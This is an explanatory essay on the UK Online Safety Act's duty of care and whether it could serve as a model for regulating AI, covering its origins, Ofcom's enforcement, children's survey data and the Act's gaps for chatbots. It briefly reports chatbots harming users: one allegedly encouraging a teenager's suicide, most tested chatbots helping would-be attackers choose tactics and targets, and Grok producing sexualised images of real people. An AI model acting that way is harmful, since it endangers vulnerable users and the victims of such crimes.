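# The UK Online Safety Act's duty of care as a model for regulating AI

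## Where the duty of care came from

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the United Kingdom's main law on the safety of social media and search engines. It was built for those services, but it might also be a model for regulating artificial intelligence. The Act requires companies to assess the risks their services create and take proportionate steps to reduce them. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, writes the codes of practice that set out those steps and can penalise companies that fall short.

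The Act is based on the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. British law had applied this duty to manufacturers, landowners and employers for decades before anyone proposed it for social media.

### Negligence and workplace safety

The duty of care ordinarily belongs to the law of negligence, the court-made rules under which an injured person can claim compensation from whoever carelessly caused the injury. Accounts of the duty usually start with Donoghue v Stevenson, the 1932 case of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, as does *Digital Duty of Care* (2025), an explainer from the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch. The law professor Lorna Woods and the former civil servant William Perrin later applied the idea to social media. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) lists four things that a claimant in negligence must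 prove: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of reasonable care, that this caused the damage, and that the damage was not too remote to foresee. Such a claim concerns one past injury to one person. Courts hesitate to compensate mental suffering short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they seldom hold a defendant liable for what somebody else did.

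Parliament has filled some of these gaps by writing duties of care into statute. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is arguably the most widely applied of them. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 creates a narrower duty, covering only health and safety, towards other people whom the business may affect. The Act sets the goal and mostly leaves employers to choose the means by assessing the risks. Detailed regulations apply where the risks are very great, as with major industrial accidents, and a few activities, such as storing explosives, need a licence. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive can order a firm to improve its practices or stop an activity before anyone is injured, with prosecution as the last resort.

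The duty requires only "reasonably practicable" precautions, which excludes some that are physically possible. The test weighs the risk against the cost of removing it, and an employer can omit a precaution only by showing that its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. An employer must therefore fit a machine guard that costs a few hundred pounds and saves a worker's hand, but need not rebuild a workshop to remove a remote chance of a bruise. An employer also does not breach the duty by failing to guard against an unknown danger.

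The 1974 Act already covers some AI. Section 6 puts duties on anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work, and ministers confirmed, in reply to a parliamentary question of May 2018, that this applies to AI and machine learning software. Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* reproduces the answer. The Trust, a charitable foundation of which Perrin was a trustee, then asked an official ethics committee where the risk assessments were, in its *Response to Committee on Standards in Public Life Review of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

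### The proposal for social media

Perrin traces the proposal to a meeting in 2017. In *Technology companies can be regulated like every other thing on earth* (Samarthya-Howard, 2024), he recalls that children's charities described terrible things happening to children online, and that a Facebook representative replied, in effect, that little could be done. The answer infuriated Perrin, who had spent part of his career regulating industries such as gas and gambling. He took the problem to Woods, who came up with a method within a week or two. They published it in blog posts for Carnegie UK Trust from early 2018 and consolidated it in *Online harm reduction* in April 2019.

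Woods and Perrin argue that a social network resembles an office, a bar or a theme park more than a publisher, because a company owns the place, lays it out and lets the public in. The company chooses the terms of service, the software and the resources for enforcing the rules, and those choices encourage some kinds of behaviour and discourage others. They draw on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who observed in 1999 that code is the architecture of the online world. They conclude that whoever makes these choices should answer for their reasonably foreseeable risks.

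Under the proposed duty, an operator would have to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that users are free from harm arising from the operation or use of the service. A second part, adapted from section 3 of the 1974 Act, protects people who do not use the service, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her there. The original plan covered only services with more than a million UK users. Woods and Perrin (2019) dropped this threshold in *Internet Harm Reduction*, arguing that children can come to terrible harm on a small network and that even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow food hygiene rules.

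The proposed method for applying the duty came from pollution control. The regulator draws up a template for measuring harm. Each company applies it to its own service, by sampling rather than watching everything users do, and publishes the result as a baseline. The company then publishes an action plan, takes comments on it from users, victims and the regulator, carries it out and measures again. If harm has fallen, the next plan builds on what worked. If harm has risen or stayed level, the company must rethink its plan, and the regulator may conclude that it has breached its duty.

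Woods and Perrin's proposal does not require proof of cause and effect. Platforms change their software so often, sometimes more than once a day, that outsiders can hardly run a long controlled trial of its effects on people. Woods and Perrin therefore invoke the precautionary principle, in a version that a UK government committee on risk developed after the public health controversies of the 1990s. It applies where there is good reason to believe that harm may occur but too much scientific uncertainty to assess the risk with confidence. This version allows the activity to go ahead under supervision, and Woods and Perrin recommended it to companies as protection against politicians who might otherwise try to ban the activity.

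An independent regulator, preferably Ofcom, would supervise the regime. It could demand information, issue enforcement notices and fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Individuals would keep their existing rights, such as the right to sue for defamation, but could not sue for breach of the new duty. This was because few people can afford to sue a large platform without legal aid, the company holds most of the relevant knowledge, and a stream of individual claims would complicate a regime aimed at systemic faults. Woods and Perrin suggested a "super-complaint" that designated advocacy groups could bring if the regulator was slow to act.

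The duty of care targets systems and design rather than single posts, partly because the item-by-item method of broadcasting regulation would break down at the volume of a large platform. Another reason was the EU's e-Commerce Directive, which then bound the UK. It shielded hosts from liability for material that users stored with them until they became aware that it was unlawful, and it forbade governments to require general monitoring. Woods and Perrin read it as leaving room for rules about how a platform functions. Removal also tends to come late, and Woods and Rys Farthing, of the think tank Reset Australia, note in *The dangers of pluralisation* (The Policymaker, 2024) that deleting a post achieves little once a recommendation algorithm has amplified it. The duty therefore does not demand perfection or make a platform liable for individual items of content, as Woods and Perrin explain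 in *Obliging Platforms to Accept a Duty of Care* (2021).

### The objection from free speech

The most thorough criticism came from the lawyer Graham Smith. In *Take care with that social media duty of care*, Smith (2018) found that the duties occupiers of public places owe their visitors concern personal injury and damage to property. These duties rarely extend to what one visitor does to another. Reading Football Club was liable when visiting fans broke concrete off its dilapidated terraces and threw it, injuring a policeman, because much the same had happened there less than four months earlier. But a members' club was not liable for a stabbing that came without warning. The duties do not extend to what visitors say, so a theme park has to keep its rides safe but has no duty to check what people say to each other there.

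SCL's *The internet*, an article from a British society for technology lawyers, argues that "speech is not a tripping hazard". Unlike physical hazards, words cause harm through a person who evaluates and reacts to them. A platform with a duty to prevent emotional harm must therefore predict how strangers will react, and the lower the threshold of harm, the more lawful speech it will suppress to be safe. Smith considers an appeal procedure for the person who posted only a partial remedy, because readers also have an interest in the material and will never see it if the poster does not pursue an appeal.

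His other argument is that, constitutionally, people must be able to know in advance which of their words a platform may have to act against. *A Ten Point Rule of Law Test for a Social Media Duty* (Smith, 2019) lists ten matters that any duty would have to settle, including what counts as harm, how much risk triggers the duty to act, and whether collateral damage to lawful speech can cancel it. He argues that leaving the answers to a regulator compounds the problem, because Parliament would then be delegating policy to an agency instead of to a policeman or a judge. In *Online Harms Deconstructed* (Smith, 2020), written after the government had consulted on its plans, he still argued that vague rules produce arbitrary enforcement and that transparency and appeals cannot remove the arbitrariness.

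Woods and Perrin answered objections of this kind by arguing that a company can lower risk without targeting opinions, for example by checking ages, improving its reporting tools or changing what its algorithms promote. Woods wrote in Carnegie UK Trust's *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms* (December 2019) that takedown would be a last resort, though the right response to some material, such as images of child sexual abuse. She also argued that the European Convention on Human Rights gives free expression no automatic priority. A state may restrict it by law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion, and must sometimes act to protect private life, which includes a person's psychological integrity. Smith's offline duties stop at physical injury, which Woods and Perrin considered a shortcoming that statute could fix. The criminal law already recognised emotional harm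 in offences such as stalking and coercive control. They answered the charge of vagueness by pointing to Ofcom, which had been protecting television audiences from "offensive and harmful material" since 2003 and had worked out what that meant.

The reply is more convincing about design than about vagueness. Television channels choose what they broadcast, so Ofcom's record with them is weak evidence of how a platform would treat other people's speech. The harm reduction cycle also counts "artefacts", which include types of content as well as features of the system, so a company under pressure to reduce the count may find that deleting posts is the cheapest way. Woods conceded that it may be hard to distinguish what a company does because the state requires it from what it does by choice.

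Smith's argument depends on who is speaking. He wrote that treating users' behaviour as a cost generated by the platform is something like equating the sparks from a locomotive with what passengers say to each other in the carriages. A chatbot's sentences are closer to the sparks, because they come from the company's own machine.

### From the White Paper to the Act

The government took up the idea within about a year, after The Daily Telegraph and children's charities campaigned for it. The Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 proposed a statutory duty of care enforced by a regulator, which Woods and Perrin welcomed in Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019). By December they had misgivings, and Woods (2019) complained in *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms* that the plans put too much emphasis on notice and takedown (removing material after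 someone reports it), with a series of codes for particular kinds of content.

That same month Woods, Perrin and their colleague Maeve Walsh published their own bill. The Carnegie UK Trust draft has 20 sections, and much of it amends the Communications Act 2003, which already gave Ofcom most of its powers. Section 2 contains the general duty, followed by an open-ended list of harms that includes terrorism, hate speech, fraud and threats to democracy. Operators must make "suitable and sufficient" assessments of risk, a phrase the drafters took from 1999 workplace regulations and which also appears in the 2023 Act. Ofcom would have to approve eight codes. Six deal with general matters such as service design and how people find content, and only child sexual abuse and national security have their own codes. The duty would bind operators from the day the law came into force, even if Ofcom had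 not finished any of the codes.

Ministers drafted a different law, the Online Safety Bill, in 2021. Woods and Perrin welcomed the draft but listed areas that needed further work, according to the University of Essex's *Duty of Care team responds to draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). The main complaint about the Bill, made later in Carnegie UK Trust's *Is the regime systemic?*, was that it had "no overarching duty of care" and so lacked a clear statement that operators have an obligation towards the safety of their users. The Bill still had no overarching duty when it received royal assent on 26 October 2023.

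The Act has many duties in place of the single duty, and the central ones concern kinds of content. All regulated services have duties about illegal content, and services that children are likely to use also have duties about content harmful to children. Earlier versions of the Bill also gave the largest platforms duties about legal content harmful to adults. Smith's objection applied most strongly to these, because the state would have been pressing companies to act on speech that it did not itself forbid. The government dropped those duties while the Bill was going through Parliament.

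Farthing and Woods describe what was lost when one general duty was replaced by several. Duties tied to content do not easily cover designs that do harm whatever the content, such as "dark patterns", which deceive users. A company also decides how its recommendation system will work, and how to staff its moderation team, before anyone has posted anything. A general duty would apply at that point, whereas a company that has to look for designated kinds of content ends up assessing a service that is already full of it. The House of Lords secured a partial correction late in the bill's passage. According to *Safety by design*, which introduces an explainer by Woods, cross-party pressure there led the government to add an opening section under which the Act's duties seek to secure services that are "safe by design". The section states a purpose but does not change the list of duties.

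Splitting the duty gave companies some certainty, because they can now read in the Act which crimes and kinds of material they have to deal with. This goes part of the way towards passing Smith's ten tests. Splitting the duty looks less favourable for AI, because Parliament left out the general duty that Woods and Perrin had proposed. They valued a general duty because it could keep up with services that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the law.

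## How the Act works and what it has achieved

### One service through the cycle

A hypothetical image-sharing app, Pixwren, has 900,000 monthly users in the UK and worldwide revenue of £40 million a year. Its users post pictures, comment on them and message each other, and an algorithm chooses what each user sees. Under the Act, Pixwren is a "user-to-user service" because users can encounter content that other users have uploaded or shared.

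Pixwren had until 16 March 2025 to finish its illegal content risk assessment under section 9. The Act lists more than 130 priority offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, fraud and intimate image abuse. Pixwren has to estimate how likely its users are to encounter illegal content of these kinds, and how likely offenders are to use the app to commit these offences. It must consider who its users are, how the algorithm spreads pictures and which functions make an offence easier. It might conclude that the risk of intimate image abuse is high, because anyone can post from a throwaway account and the algorithm promotes whatever attracts attention fastest. Pixwren must repeat the assessment before any significant change to its design, so it would have to assess the risks of livestreaming before launching it.

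The safety duties in section 10 began the next day, 17 March. Pixwren must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering priority illegal content and to mitigate the risks it found. It must also minimise how long such content stays up, and take down any illegal content swiftly once it knows about it. Which measures are proportionate depends on the assessment's findings and on the provider's size and capacity.

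The Act also imposes duties to protect children. By April 2025 every service had to work out whether children were likely to use it. Pixwren has no age checks and plenty of teenage users, so it also had to complete a children's risk assessment under section 11 by 24 July. The duties in section 12, which depend on the type of content, applied from 25 July. Pixwren must prevent children of any age from encountering "primary priority content", which means pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Unless it bans this material for everyone, it needs "highly effective" age assurance (a method of checking or estimating whether a user is a child). It must also protect the age groups at risk from "priority content", such as bullying, hatred, violence and dangerous stunts.

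Pixwren has to keep written records of its assessments and the measures it has taken. Only certain large services must publish a summary and send Ofcom a copy. Woods and Perrin had wanted every company to publish its baseline and action plan, but under the Act Pixwren need not show its assessment to anyone outside the company unless Ofcom asks. Ofcom can demand it with a legally binding information request, and can make the company name a senior manager who may be prosecuted if it gives a false answer or none. Ofcom has also sent such requests to the largest platforms. *Protecting children online*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that Ofcom was deeply concerned about what platforms' feeds showed to children, and that it reported TikTok and YouTube had not committed to any significant changes.

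### The codes and the safe harbour

Ofcom's codes of practice set out what being "proportionate" means for a company by listing recommended measures. Some measures, such as naming a person accountable for safety, apply to every service, while others depend on the service's size and the risks the company has found. Under the first codes, for instance, a service with more than 700,000 monthly UK users and a high risk of hosting child sexual abuse images should compare uploads with a database of known images (hash matching).

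The codes are not compulsory, but under section 49 a provider that adopts the recommended measures counts as complying with the matching duty. A provider that chooses other measures must record how they satisfy the duty, and it loses the certainty that the codes give. Most companies therefore have good reason to adopt the recommended measures and do no more.

Critics, including the Online Safety Network, a campaign group that Woods advises, regard this safe harbour as the regime's main weakness. Section 10 bases a company's safety duty on the risks it has found, but section 49 largely removes that link. In its own assessment, Pixwren attributes a high risk of intimate image abuse to throwaway accounts and the algorithm. The first codes required moderation and a complaints system, but had no measure aimed at either cause. Pixwren could adopt every measure in the codes, leave both features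 unchanged and still comply.

Parliament chose part of this design. It put section 49 in the Act, and Schedule 4 requires the measures in a code to be proportionate, technically feasible and detailed enough for providers to understand what they involve. A measure telling providers to deal with every risk they find would probably not meet those requirements. Ofcom also presented its first codes as a foundation to build on as it gathered evidence. If companies were liable for every risk they recorded, they would have a motive to record fewer. The present system also gives them a motive to understate risk, because a company that rates its risks as low has fewer measures to take.

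Ofcom has since lengthened the list. In June 2025 it began consulting on additional measures, which included more automatic detection of illegal images and limits on who can interact with children's livestreams. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. These measures address the harm in the Pixwren example, about 18 months after the duties began. On 16 November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stronger rules on that material. Ofcom can fill particular gaps this way, but it has to gather evidence, consult and publish for each new kind of harm, and only Parliament can change section 49.

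### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Qualifying revenue is, broadly, what the regulated service earns worldwide. The 10% figure sets the maximum only when that revenue exceeds £180 million. Pixwren earns £40 million, so its maximum fine is £18 million, or 45% of a year's revenue. For a company that earns £2 billion, the maximum is £200 million. A small company can therefore be fined a much larger share of its revenue than a large one, although Ofcom must still set a proportionate fine.

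Actual fines have been much smaller. Ofcom's online safety director, Oliver Griffiths, reported 31 fines on 11 providers in *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter of 6 October to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The fines totalled just over £7 million, averaging roughly £230,000 each. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

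Many of the fines concern age checks on pornography, for which Ofcom opened an enforcement programme in January 2025. It fined AVS Group, which runs a network of pornography sites, £1 million in December 2025. In September 2026 it fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request (Ofcom, 2026). The site has since introduced checks. Ofcom also fined Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nude pictures, £50,000 over age checks in November 2025. The message board 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court when Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer information requests.

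By that month Ofcom had opened 21 investigations covering 69 sites and apps, most of them small. It chose small services that posed specific risks. Griffiths explained that the vast majority of these are based overseas, where recovering a debt can depend on finding the owners and on whether a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. He expects larger companies to be more likely to pay because they usually have assets in the UK.

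Ofcom has recently begun investigating some of those larger companies. In September 2026 it opened an investigation into Aylo, the provider of Pornhub, over its age checks (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta's compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026), opened on 6 October, also covers Meta's children's risk assessments. The Meta case matters more for the regime as a whole because a company's risk assessment determines which measures it has to take. If a regulator never challenged poor assessments, companies could in effect choose their own measures.

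If fines fail, Ofcom can ask a court for business disruption measures, which require payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service or internet providers to block it. Griffiths listed several obstacles. Ofcom must show that the breach is continuing, so a site can escape the order by blocking UK visitors and then reopen later. Ofcom also cannot get an order merely because a company has not paid a fine, and an interim order needs nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested removing these limits and letting an order extend to mirror sites without a new hearing. He also raised the possibility of letting Ofcom order urgent action without a court, with safeguards.

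The Act has also produced results other than fines. *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (Ofcom, 2026) reports that Ofcom's supervision staff persuaded several sites dedicated to harmful content to block UK users or introduce age checks without a formal investigation. X has agreed to closer monitoring, and in October Ofcom (2026) announced that it had received the company's first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag.

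The regime has also burdened people who run small, low-risk services. In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran a London cycling forum and hosted some 300 other small communities, announced plans to close them all before the duties began, citing the work involved and the personal liability. A forum for hamster owners also announced its closure. Ofcom responded that small, low-risk services need only a few measures, and it published a digital guide to help them. But the Act has no general exemption for small services, so a volunteer who runs one must still complete the assessments and stay responsible for them.

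### Whether children see less harmful material

Section 63 of the Act requires Ofcom to review how common content harmful to children is and how severely it harms them. In the first such review, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published on 22 October, Ofcom found no significant change in the proportion of children encountering harmful content in the first nine months of the children's duties. According to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), Ofcom also had no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe. The measure counts how many children saw such content, not how often each saw it, so a child who used to see ten suicide videos a week and now sees one would count the same in both periods.

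Ofcom had published more detailed figures in May, from an earlier survey. Its *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares 1,396 children aged 11 to 17, questioned in spring 2025, with 1,625 questioned in November and December, about four months after the duties began. Each child said which types of harmful content on a list they had come across in the past four weeks.

| What children aged 11 to 17 recalled from the past four weeks | Before the duties | Four months after |
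|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content on the list | 70% | 73% |
| Primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Content that upset, scared or made them uncomfortable (asked without a list) | 29% | 24% |

For samples of this size, the margin of error on the first two changes is about three percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small fall in primary priority content but not a large one. The row for primary priority content is also the fairest test of the Act, because services must prevent children from seeing this material. The total in the first row is very broad. Its bullying category includes players who deliberately spoil an online game, which age checks and filters are unlikely to stop.

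The fall in the last row is more encouraging, and Ofcom suggested it might reflect a decline in the most egregious content. It also advised caution, since children may misremember what they saw and how it made them feel. All the figures rely on children's recollections. The survey also has no comparison group of children whom the Act does not protect, so it cannot show what would have happened without the duties.

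Children noticed the new age checks, but what algorithms showed them did not change much. Among children with a social media profile, the share asked by a service to prove their age rose from 41% to 51% between July 2025 and January 2026. Within this group, the share who had faced a check stricter than entering their birthday rose from 25% to 43%. Only 5% of children said they had got round an age check. Personal feeds remained the most common route to harmful content, at 37% before the duties and 35% after.

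### What the Act's architects told the Lords

On 3 November 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked four people who had shaped the Act whether it could still achieve its aims or needed fundamental reform. Three of their answers are in the transcript, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), which the witnesses had not yet had a chance to correct.

Sir Jeremy Wright, the responsible minister when the government produced the White Paper, gave two explanations for the lack of change. The first was that online harms keep multiplying, so a regime that appears to be making no progress may be keeping pace with a growing problem. The second was that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". The first may be true, but Ofcom's figures cannot confirm it without a comparison group, and it could be used to excuse almost any result.

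Woods admitted that she had made assumptions, "which perhaps proved unfounded", about how far Ofcom would go without explicit instructions. She said Ofcom had concentrated on takedown systems and highly effective age checks, which the Act specifically requires. She added that the codes had arrived late and enforcement was only beginning, which makes the regime hard to judge. The survey fits her account fairly well, since children noticed the most change in age checks. But under the children's codes, risky services are also supposed to keep harmful content out of children's feeds. The figure for feeds has barely changed, which suggests weak compliance as well as a narrow focus.

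Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft bill, thought Ofcom had misread the law. By his account, Ofcom told the committee in writing that platforms have no proactive obligation to scan for illegal content. Collins replied that section 10 contains a duty to prevent access to it. He argued that Parliament had expected companies to look for such content and make it hard to find, rather than wait for a complaint. He contrasted this with Canada's new Safe Social Media Act, which expressly rules out an obligation to scan.

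The wording of section 10 partly supports Collins, because it requires measures to "prevent" people from encountering priority illegal content. But those measures must also be proportionate, so Ofcom can decide when scanning is justified, and the codes already recommend it for some services. If Collins is right, Ofcom could do considerably more under the present law, whereas on Ofcom's reading Parliament would have to specify what it wants.

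### The turn to fixed rules

Ministers have started to specify what the duty requires. In February 2026 the government announced that platforms would have to remove an intimate image shared without consent within 48 hours of a report. Section 10 already required them to take down illegal content "swiftly" once they knew of it. The new limit replaces a judgement about speed with a fixed deadline, so victims can check for themselves whether a platform has met it. The deadline applies whatever the company's risk assessment found.

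The government also plans to ban social media companies from offering their services to children under 16. This goes further, because it keeps younger teenagers off those services instead of trying to make the services safe enough for them. The ban still depends on age assurance, and existing age limits have worked badly. Ofcom's May report found that 90% of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one service with a minimum age of 13 or more, although some of them may have had supervised YouTube accounts, which are allowed. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) rejected one popular method for the ban, inferring a user's age from behaviour, because it works only after a child has signed up and used the service for some time. On 29 October Ofcom published an assessment of how companies could reliably tell whether someone is 16, but the government and Parliament had yet to decide how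 the ban would work.

Wright told the Lords that he had originally preferred a duty of care to a list of dos and don'ts because, in this field, a list is out of date almost as soon as it is written. This is less of a problem for the 48-hour limit, which concerns a familiar wrong with an obvious remedy, than for the ban, which depends on a definition of social media. Children may move to whatever falls outside that definition. For now the duties continue alongside both measures, and in August Ofcom wrote to remind platforms that the planned ban had not affected their existing obligations.

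## Which AI services the Act covers

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act less than a year after ChatGPT appeared and wrote its definitions with social media and search engines in mind. The Act covers an AI service only if the service fits one of those definitions.

Ofcom explained how the Act applies to AI services in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (8 November 2024). Two incidents in particular prompted the letter. An American teenager had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot that played a character from Game of Thrones. The week before the letter, Ofcom heard that users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, including Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after seeing self-harm material on social media, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16.

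Ofcom held that the Act already covered much generative AI (models that create text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt). It urged companies to start preparing for their duties.

### Sharing, searching and pornography

An AI service is a user-to-user service if it lets people share a chatbot's output with other users, talk to a chatbot together in a group chat, or build chatbots and publish them for others. Ofcom treats everything these user-built chatbots produce as user-generated content. A platform has the same duties for a fraudulent deepfake as for a fraudster's own video, wherever the user made it.

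An AI tool that searches more than one website or database is a search service. Ofcom's example is a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice sites and patient forums. User-to-user and search services must both carry out risk assessments and meet the safety duties.

A service that can generate pornography must use highly effective age assurance to keep children from accessing it. This requirement is a much lighter burden because it brings no general duty to assess or reduce other risks. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* makes clear that it applies only to images, video and audio, so a chatbot that conducts sexual role-play purely in writing does not come under the Act this way.

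If a companion app lets people design characters and publish them in a library, it is a user-to-user service, and its provider must assess and reduce the risk that a published character will, for example, encourage a user to kill himself. The safety duties do not cover a private conversation with a character the company wrote itself, because that conversation is not user-generated content. This is so even though a teenager could have the same conversation with a user's published character, and the duties would cover it.

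An assistant that searches the web is also only partly covered. The duties apply to its answer when it searches several sites for a question about medication, but not when it answers the next question from its training alone. The user may not notice the difference.

The Act covers an image generator with no means of sharing only if it can produce pornography, and then it needs age checks. This is why Ofcom fined Itai Tech over age checks and not over the fake nudes. The Act gives such a site no duty to stop an adult from making a fake nude of a colleague, but if that adult posts the picture on Pixwren, the image-sharing app from the earlier example, Pixwren does have duties about it.

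Ofcom said on 3 February 2026 that a chatbot is "not subject to regulation at all" if it talks to only one user at a time, does not search the web, cannot share its output and cannot generate pornography. Ofcom's 2024 letter had concentrated on what the Act covered, so companies and parents could easily have missed how much the Act left out.

These boundaries have little to do with how dangerous a service is. A chatbot that helps a user plan a fraud is no safer without a share button, yet a company could take its chatbot's output outside the safety duties by removing the button. The definitions made more sense for social media, where the harm usually came from one user's content reaching another.

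### The Grok investigation

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has an account on the social network X and is also available as a separate service. In early January 2026, there were widespread reports that people were using Grok's account on X to digitally undress real people in pictures and to make sexualised images of children.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). It asked whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, including before making significant changes to the service. It also asked whether X had taken appropriate steps to keep intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material from UK users, had removed such material swiftly, and had kept pornography from children. By 15 January X said it had introduced measures to stop the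 Grok account from creating intimate images of people. X was also facing a great deal of bad publicity, so it is hard to know how much Ofcom's intervention contributed to the change.

Ofcom could do much less about xAI. In its statement of 3 February, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by the standalone Grok service. Images that a chatbot creates without searching the internet come under the Act only if they are pornographic or if people can share them with other users of the chatbot. X therefore had duties about a picture that the Grok account posted on X, but the illegal content duties did not apply if a user made the same picture on xAI's own service and saved it to his phone. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography.

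Other laws covered part of what the Act missed. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, even if the user never shares it. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining how the companies developed and deployed Grok, whether they processed personal data lawfully and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images, questions that arise even if nobody shares the images.

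According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), some users who had not proved their age could still reach pornography behind X's age gates. The fault arose only under specific conditions and had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. On 14 October, after X had corrected the fault, Ofcom set aside the part of the investigation that concerned children, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content.

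Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision by then, nine months after it opened the case, and it promised a further update before the end of the year. If it finds grounds to think that X broke the law, it must publish its provisional view and let X respond before deciding. Ofcom has therefore not yet ruled on how thoroughly a platform must assess an image generator before adding it to a social network. Its ruling would matter to the many other platforms that now have their own generators.

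### The power to extend the Act

The government had noticed the gap before the Grok reports. In December 2025 the technology secretary told a Commons committee that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots. On 2 March 2026 ministers proposed a new clause for the Crime and Policing Bill, then in the House of Lords. They conceded in the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the Online Safety Act had "an uneven application to generative AI services".

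The clause became section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act. Section 216A allows the secretary of state to amend that Act by regulation to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, and from people using AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. Ministers can give AI companies the same duties that platforms already have, or similar ones, to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. They can also give Ofcom matching powers to demand information, write codes and impose fines.

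The definition of an AI service covers any internet service that can generate AI content, however small a part of the service that is, so a supermarket website with a help bot would qualify. Ministers can exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds. Nothing changes for these companies until ministers make regulations.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's safety online, wanted Parliament to act at once and proposed a set of criminal offences. One of them, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or threatening national security, to supply one without assessing that risk, or to release one without taking steps against a risk the provider had found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison. For users under 18, the offences would also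 have covered legal material harmful to children, including content about eating disorders and bullying, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

Part of this resembles a duty of care with prison as the penalty, since it would have required companies to assess and reduce risks before launch. But the text would also have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that "produces" the forbidden content, and it does not mention how careful the supplier was. Users keep finding ways round the safeguards of general-purpose chatbots, so even a careful company might have committed the offence. A duty of care avoids this because liability depends on whether the company took reasonable steps.

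The Lords approved the offences on 18 March. MPs rejected them on 14 April, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. The government offered a progress report instead, which Kidron called "process not action". Two days later she asked the Lords to insist on her amendments and lost by 121 votes to 115, according to the division record in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

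Some law firms have nevertheless told their clients that the offence exists. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new crime of making available a chatbot that generates prohibited content, and a summary by Wiggin makes the same mistake. Parliament did create narrower offences. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) lists one for making or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images and another for "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images. These offences target tools made or adapted for the purpose, whereas Kidron's would have applied to any chatbot.

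### Regulations or an Act

Kidron's main complaint about the government's power was that it deals only with illegal harms, so it does not cover a chatbot that manipulates or controls a child without producing anything unlawful. She told the Lords about Megan Garcia's son Sewell, who killed himself after a Character.AI chatbot had, in her account, coerced and bullied him and finally encouraged him to do it. She said a parent in that position has nowhere to turn, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police do not regard a chatbot as a person they can pursue. The lack of individual redress goes back to Woods and Perrin's proposal, which deliberately excluded individual claims.

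She also said that the clause ignored chatbots that help people plan crimes. She cited a test by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help potential attackers in the United States with tactics and targets. This criticism goes too far, because the clause covers the use of AI to facilitate priority offences, which include terrorism. Ministers could therefore require a company to reduce the risk that its chatbot will help a terrorist choose a target. They could not use the clause for crimes that are neither priority offences nor committed through the content itself.

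It is less clear how the law would judge a chatbot's own words. Many offences depend on what a person intended, and when a chatbot encourages suicide, there may be no person who intended it to. Section 216A allows ministers to amend the parts of the Online Safety Act that mention bots, so they can address this in regulations. They will have to decide whose state of mind, if anyone's, counts.

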